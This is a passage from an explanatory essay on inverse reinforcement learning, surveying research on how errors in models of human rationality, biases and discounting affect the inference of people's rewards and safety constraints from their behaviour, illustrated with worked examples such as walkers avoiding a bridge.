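$$\text{expected squared error in the rewards} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model}$$

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that once a rising reward has made an option less attractive, raising that reward further never makes the option more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails, but they think it holds for many natural biases.

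When a person has false beliefs about what their actions will lead to, the error in the model has been shown to be at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. This limit can be very loose because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on a reward one step later. If γ is 0.99, the factor is 10,000.

In the simulations, errors in the inferred reward grew gradually. In one set, walkers crossed a grid with lava traps, where each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Walkers who underestimated this chance passed up a safe, nearby reward to head for a distant one. The more they underestimated it, the further the inferred reward was from the true one.

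Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and tried to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's location improved as the model of the players improved. This is the best evidence from real people that small errors in the model do little harm to the inference, but the test was easier than modelling people in practice. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then created models of varying accuracy by mixing that program with a near-perfect player in different proportions. A modeller in practice wouldn't have an accurate imitation of the players to start from.

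Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead work out which errors can never mislead an analyst who has unlimited data. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best actions if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Walkers who weigh the accident risk correctly meet this condition, but those who treat a 1% risk as 4% don't, because they usually take the worse route. If the analyst wants to rank every possible way of behaving, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β. No error is harmless if the analyst assumes perfect choice.

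A wrong discount rate, or a wrong account of what actions lead to, can also make the wrong actions appear best. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct value does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, although in 2023 they had presumed that it would. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of rewards rank all behaviour identically and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated, even a tiny error in the discount rate can lead to a difference of 0.5.

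For example, suppose a person gains 9 on entering a square and loses 10 one step later. If they value the next step at 0.9 of the present one, the two amounts cancel out, and an observer can't detect either from their behaviour. An analyst who assumes 0.95 would value the pair at 9 − 9.5, or −0.5. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 would change the analyst's figure to −500 without changing the person's behaviour.

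Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between two sets of rewards, since two sets of very small rewards can be close together and still make opposite behaviour optimal. They also object that Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes only one set of rewards fits the data best, which is rarely true. Both criticisms of the guarantee are fair, but the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's own theorems rely on rewards that few people are likely to have, and they acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might avoid the problem.

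### Why constraints may be more fragile than rewards

The theorems don't carry over directly to constraints, and in one respect the results are reversed. A wrong value of β is harmless when inferring rewards because the analyst can compensate by scaling all the rewards, which keeps their order the same. Constraint inference usually takes the rewards as given, so the error can distort the inferred constraints instead. An analyst who overestimates how reliably people choose may infer a ban from behaviour that was mostly random.

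Constraints are safer in another respect, because fixing the rewards in advance rules out hidden pairs of gains and losses, which should prevent the failure in the last example. False beliefs about danger still matter, as in the example of the hiker on the ledge.

The encouraging result from Hong and colleagues probably doesn't apply to absolute bans. It concerns quantities that can be slightly wrong, such as the value of reaching a goal, whereas a route is either forbidden or allowed. A small change in the model can push a possible ban over the algorithm's threshold, and the robot then never uses a route it had used regularly.

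Constraints are useful because they hold when circumstances change, but this also means that a false ban can keep a robot off the better route when a false penalty no longer would. Suppose the detour deteriorates until it costs 16. The walkers who treat 1% as 4% would then switch to the direct route, which they judge to cost 8. A robot that had learned the inflated accident cost of 400 would switch too, but one that had learned a ban would keep taking the detour.

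### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour, provided the analyst knows the kind of irrationality. Every bias they simulated except loss aversion had at least one setting at which it led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

A rational person may act the same way regardless of their goals. In the driving simulation, the car had to deal with traffic ahead, and the analyst had to infer which of four sets of rewards the driver had. Before the analyst saw any driving, each set had a 25% chance of being correct.

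| Steps the simulated driver looks ahead | Typical probability given to the true rewards | Similarity of rewards inferred by a second method (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of their rewards, so the analyst learned almost nothing about those rewards. Drivers who looked only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and tried to overtake if they cared a lot.

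Known departures from rationality can also make behaviour more informative about constraints. Suppose the accident risk on the direct route is 3%, so its expected cost is 7 and the detour is the better choice even without a ban. Five detours by walkers who weigh the risk correctly are then weak evidence, favouring a ban by only about 5 to 1. But walkers who ignore the danger would normally go direct unless something else stopped them. If five of them take the detour, an analyst who knows that they ignore the danger can infer a ban with odds of 41,500 to 1.

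This works only if the analyst is right about the bias. If the five walkers were weighing the risk correctly, the analyst would treat their behaviour as very strong evidence for a ban when it was hardly evidence at all. Chan and colleagues accept that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it.

They also suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that robots learn more from them. That would be risky if the robot were learning constraints. The short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed showed this by leaving the road to overtake. An algorithm that assumed its demonstrators obeyed every rule would conclude that driving off the road was allowed.

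## Whether irrationality can be told apart from unusual preferences or beliefs

To correct for a bias, an analyst has to know that the person has it, but a defender of rational choice can nearly always explain the behaviour by the person's preferences or beliefs instead. Suppose someone walks the long way round every day instead of crossing a footbridge. Perhaps they hate heights. If they climb mountains at weekends, perhaps they think this bridge is unsafe. If they have read an engineer's report that says it is safe, perhaps they enjoy the walk. Critics object that a theory which can assume any beliefs and preferences can't be refuted.

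The objection is fair if beliefs and preferences are free to vary. Expected utility theory rules out some patterns of choice only if the modeller limits what people can care about. More than half of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers chose the safer option in one problem and the riskier one in the other, which no utility function for money can explain. But a defender could say that winning nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a guaranteed $25,000. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the managers were choosing between different outcomes in the two problems, so their choices don't violate the theory.

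Modellers avoid this ambiguity by making assumptions in advance. Economists who estimate the value of a statistical life assume that people's beliefs about risk match the accident figures, and most methods of constraint inference assume a fixed reward. Any error in these assumptions then distorts the estimates of everything else. For example, someone who boards a dangerous boat because they underestimate the risk will seem to place a low value on their life.

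### Four reasons to avoid a bridge

Suppose the bridge and the road round cost the same as the direct route and the detour in the earlier example. The bridge costs 5, including 1 for a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100, and the road costs 6. Four explanations fit a noisily rational walker (with β equal to 1) who keeps taking the road:

- **A preference.** The walker dislikes heights, which adds 3 to the cost of the bridge.
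- **A false belief.** The walker thinks the chance of an accident is 4%.
- **A bias.** The walker knows that the chance is 1% but treats it as 4%.
- **A constraint.** The walker has promised never to use the bridge.

The first three all lead the walker to weigh the cost of the bridge as 8. The table gives the chance that the walker crosses on a given day.

| Situation | Preference | False belief | Bias | Constraint |
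|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| The road gets worse and costs 10 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| An engineer tells the walker that the risk is 1% | 12% | 73% | 12% | 0 |
| Repairs remove the risk, and the walker knows it | 27% | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Watching more ordinary walks will never distinguish the first three explanations, because they predict exactly the same behaviour. Changing the situation can distinguish them, but only with further assumptions. For example, a walker will look biased if they don't trust the engineer, or if their dislike of heights fades once the bridge feels solid.

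### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They divide a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes every bias. The person's policy π is the complete list of what they would do in each situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if

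$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. This is easy to prove, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the reward is. More data on behaviour wouldn't narrow down the reward, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

The same reasoning applies to constraints. Any set of constraints that permits taking the road is consistent with the walker's behaviour, given a suitable account of how the walker chooses.

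Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The walker wants nothing and takes the road mechanically.
- The walker wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
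- The walker wants to do the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, which any successful explanation has to reproduce anyway. A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs more but don't prove it, and the comparison depends on using a reasonable programming language.

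We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the person's goal and how well they plan. If someone who wants to avoid accidents and plans fairly well would take the road, so would someone who wants accidents and plans correspondingly badly, and the two descriptions are almost equally long.

Despite these results, people routinely work out what others want, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this requires shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them. An analyst who assumes that walkers generally want to stay alive can discard the mirror image, but would still have to choose between a dislike of heights and an exaggerated fear of accidents.

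### What choices leave open when the model is right

Someone's behaviour can leave their preferences ambiguous even if the analyst knows how they make choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data would leave several possible rewards. This ambiguity matters a lot for learning what the person values, though little for only getting a robot to imitate them.

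Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. If a noisily rational person discounts the future exponentially, by the same percentage at each step, all the rewards that fit their behaviour make the same actions best in that environment. For example, the ambiguity between the earlier gain of 9 and loss of 10 is harmless if the analyst discounts at the same rate as the person.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this breaks down for people who discount in other ways. They give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome t steps away is divided by 1 + t, the value of the whole plan is positive at first, but the value of exercising is negative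 once the person has joined:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1 \qquad\qquad -16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1$$

Three people with these preferences could therefore behave differently. A resolute person joins and exercises. A naive person joins, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and never joins, so an observer might wrongly conclude that they don't care about fitness.

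Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy versions of all three types, some other reward always leads to the same behaviour but makes a different plan best for someone who discounts exponentially. This is true in almost any environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, unless the two ways of discounting give the next step the same weight. It is true even if the analyst knows exactly how the person discounts.

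Suppose that taking off a hot respirator brings a worker relief worth 5 now and harm worth 10 an hour later. A worker who halves the value of anything an hour away is indifferent, because 5 − 10/2 = 0. A worker who feels no relief and would come to no harm is also indifferent. Both take the respirator off half the time. But an adviser who reduces the value of anything an hour away by only a tenth would tell the first worker to keep it on, because 5 − 9 = −4, and would have no advice for the second.

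Asking both workers to decide an hour in advance would distinguish them, since the first would then prefer to keep the respirator on. In general, observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues showed for people who discount exponentially. The proof about other kinds of discounting covers one environment at a time, so it doesn't rule out similar progress for people who discount in those ways. The proof also uses exponential discounting as the standard for what is best, which is a normative assumption.

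### Learning how people choose from goals we already know

If we know what someone wants in some tasks, we can learn from those tasks how they choose, then infer what they want in others. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around grids. Some chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the 12 also made random errors.

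The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. One version learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards. The researchers first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

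| What the analyst relied on | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The assumption that demonstrators choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| The assumption that they are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Known rewards in other tasks | 89.5% |
| A planner that starts out near-perfect and then adjusts | 86.4% |
| A planner that adjusts from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method had neither known rewards nor a starting assumption that the demonstrator was competent, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet when the demonstrator was perfect, it predicted actions in new grids better than the method in the row above, at 72% against 64%. A model can therefore predict people's actions well even when the rewards it infers for them are completely wrong.

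Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a learned planner outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning formula led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But their full results are more favourable to learning. For the six demonstrators who made no random errors, the exact formula averaged 96% and the network 87%, but for the six who did, the formula averaged only 48% and the network 92%. Real people make random errors, so the second comparison is probably more relevant.

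Both successful methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which is doubtful when the tasks involve danger. Coastal residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds but worried too little about flooding, so an analyst who learned their biases from one hazard would have misread their behaviour towards the other. The tasks with known rewards are also likely to be safe, such as games played for points, because setting up dangerous ones would be unethical.

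### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An analyst can give each explanation a probability instead of choosing one. Suppose the four explanations for avoiding the bridge start out equally likely. After five detours in a row, the probability of a constraint rises from 25% to 39%, and each of the others falls to 20%. Further detours would keep raising the probability of a constraint but would never change the relative odds of the other three. An analyst who initially thought a false belief twice as likely as a bias would still think so, however many detours they observed.

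*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* applies this approach to simple maps with places to eat. Its model allows for different preferences, beliefs about which places are open, kinds of discounting and levels of random error. For example, someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt them, or may have set off for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

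In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is barely evidence that people will infer a preference for the less frequent choice. The model's figure rises if the researchers assume beforehand that random errors are less common.

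Comparing the model with human judges has another weakness. If people agree about each other's motives because they share normative assumptions, the model's agreement with them shows that it has the same assumptions, not that the assumptions are true. The approach also works only if the model's candidate explanations include the right one.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model of habits, which allows for errors that a person repeats, on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. Noisy rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The model of habits adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes, and predicted almost as well as a program trained on many recordings of other games.

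This would stop an analyst from treating every detour as new evidence of a ban. But the researchers gave the model the players' rewards and left inferring unknown rewards to future work. The model also assumes that people are more likely to have good habits than bad ones. Like models of limited foresight, it could predict that the walker will take the road again without identifying why.

### Care as a sign of high stakes

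Once someone always avoids a danger, we can learn little from their choice of route about how bad it is. If an accident on the bridge carries a penalty of 1,000, a walker who weighs the risk correctly takes the road 99.97% of the time. If the penalty is 1 million, they practically always do. A hundred trips in a row by road would be almost equally likely in either case. But if the penalty for taking the road rose to 50, only the walker facing the 1,000 penalty should switch to the bridge.

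How people move can help separate the two cases. People step briskly over a puddle when they only risk wet feet, but near a sheer drop they slow down, test each step and hold the rail. An analyst who assumes people take more care when a catastrophe is possible can use these signs to estimate how bad a person thinks an accident would be.

Care still reflects what people believe. People who are used to a danger, like the cotton-mill workers with their knives, may show no unusual care. Someone with a phobia may grip the rail of a safe bridge as tightly as someone on a bridge that could collapse. Visible care is therefore stronger evidence that a person sees a danger than a lack of care is evidence that the danger is small.

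### Rankings and occasional exceptions

Another approach is to ask people to judge recordings of behaviour. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, have someone sort recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and indicate how far apart the groups are. Fifteen recordings in three equal groups provide 75 comparisons. The probability of preferring recording A to recording B is

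$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar{R}(A) - m}}{e^{\beta \bar{R}(A) - m} + e^{\beta \bar{R}(B)}}$$

where R̄ is the average reward per step and m is the margin between the groups. Suppose β is 1 and A's average reward is 2 higher than B's. With no margin, the formula gives an 88% chance of preferring A. With a margin of 2, the chance falls to 50%, so the algorithm has to infer a bigger difference in reward to explain the ranking. This lets it distinguish a minor violation from a serious one, which it did more accurately than earlier methods in simulations.

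The method doesn't require the recorded behaviour to be good. But its formula again assumes noisy rationality, this time in how people judge the recordings rather than how they walk. A walker who thinks the bridge has a 4% risk will rank crossings too low for the same reason they avoid crossing. An engineer could rank the recordings more accurately, but the result would then reflect the engineer's view of the danger. The method must also be given the ordinary reward for the task.

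In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) allow for people who sometimes break a rule, such as drivers who speed in an emergency. They replace each absolute ban with a penalty and estimate its size, assuming that people are noisily rational and that the reward for everything else is known.

Suppose 5 walkers in 100 cross the bridge. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have to rule out a ban on crossing. Under the new approach, crossings this rare imply that the bridge costs 2.9 more than the road, or 8.9 in total. The bridge's known cost is 5, so the penalty for breaking the rule must be about 3.9.

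This solves the problem of exceptions, but it makes a rule indistinguishable from a dislike. However long the road is, the walker behaves the same way with a penalty of 3.9 for breaking a promise as with an extra penalty of 3.9 for being high up. The analyst no longer has any reason to expect the walker to keep to the rule when the stakes rise, and that expectation was the main reason for inferring constraints separately.

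### Demonstrations that are safe but not optimal

For some purposes, we don't need to know why the walker avoids the bridge. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires demonstrators to be safe but not to choose well. The demonstrators can also want different things, and the algorithm doesn't need their goals as input.

Suppose one maintenance worker spends 10 minutes of each shift beside a machine and 2 on a ladder, while another spends 2 minutes beside the machine and 10 on the ladder. Both keep their average risk within every safety limit. If risk rises in proportion to the time spent in each place, a third worker who spends 6 minutes in each must also be within the limits, because their risk is the average of the first two workers' risks. The algorithm allows all such mixtures of demonstrated behaviour and nothing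 else.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of behaviour is guaranteed to be safe. The algorithm excludes even a routine with 1 minute in each place, because the worker would have to spend more time elsewhere and the algorithm can't assume that elsewhere is safe. If nobody crosses the bridge, a robot won't cross it either, whether or not the walkers had a good reason to avoid it.

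To guarantee that the robot will eventually also find the best safe behaviour, the researchers must assume that demonstrators are optimal or noisily rational. The safety guarantee requires that the recorded features capture everything that makes behaviour dangerous and that the demonstrations really are safe. A newcomer who unknowingly uses a dangerous path would mislead this algorithm as badly as the others.

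*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to dropping the assumption that demonstrators act optimally. Someone declares an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses by choosing badly, and the algorithm keeps every reward consistent with all the limits, without assuming a particular pattern of mistakes.

In the bridge example, suppose a walker takes the road, which costs 6, and loses at most 1 compared with the best route. The bridge must then cost at least 5. If a second walker crosses the bridge and loses at most 2, the bridge costs at most 8. The bridge's cost is therefore between 5 and 8, and we can infer this without assuming that either walker chose the best route. More walkers can narrow the range further but never widen it.

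The researchers prove that demonstrators who all choose badly can still reveal the same rewards as an optimal one, provided that their behaviour is varied enough and the limits are tight enough. They also ran a simulation in a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward, so 0 would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

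The limits are hard to choose correctly. If we assume that the first walker loses at most 0.5, the algorithm will infer that the bridge's expected cost is at least 5.5 and exclude the true value of 5. Yet to know how much the walker loses, we would normally need to know the costs of the routes, which we are trying to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results.

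Some ambiguity remains even when the limits are correct. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The researchers therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline, such as acting at random. This assumes that the demonstrators have some goal, as most walkers do.

### Asking people directly

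The simplest way to find out why someone avoids a bridge is to ask. They may say that they hate heights, that they think the bridge is dangerous, or that they promised not to use it. Asking them to estimate the risk as a percentage would also help. If the true risk is 1%, an answer of 4% suggests a false belief, while an honest answer of 1% rules one out.

A bias is harder to report, because someone who treats 1% as 4% may say only that the risk isn't worth taking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people fail to notice some of their own biases, and that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. They also describe a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky gave people a choice problem much like the one the money managers faced. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other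 side.

People may also give explanations that make them look sensible, as the students in the smoke-filled room had reason to do. Answering a question is also behaviour, so interpreting an answer requires a model of how people answer questions. If the analyst doesn't restrict that model, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns. The assumption that people usually say roughly what they think is normative, though fairly modest.

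Answers are more useful when they predict something the analyst can check. Suppose the walker says the risk is 4%, and an engineer then convinces them it is 1%. If they cross on each of the next five days, the crossings favour a false belief over a dislike of heights or a bias by about 8,700 to 1. However, a walker who only wanted to please the engineer would also have crossed.
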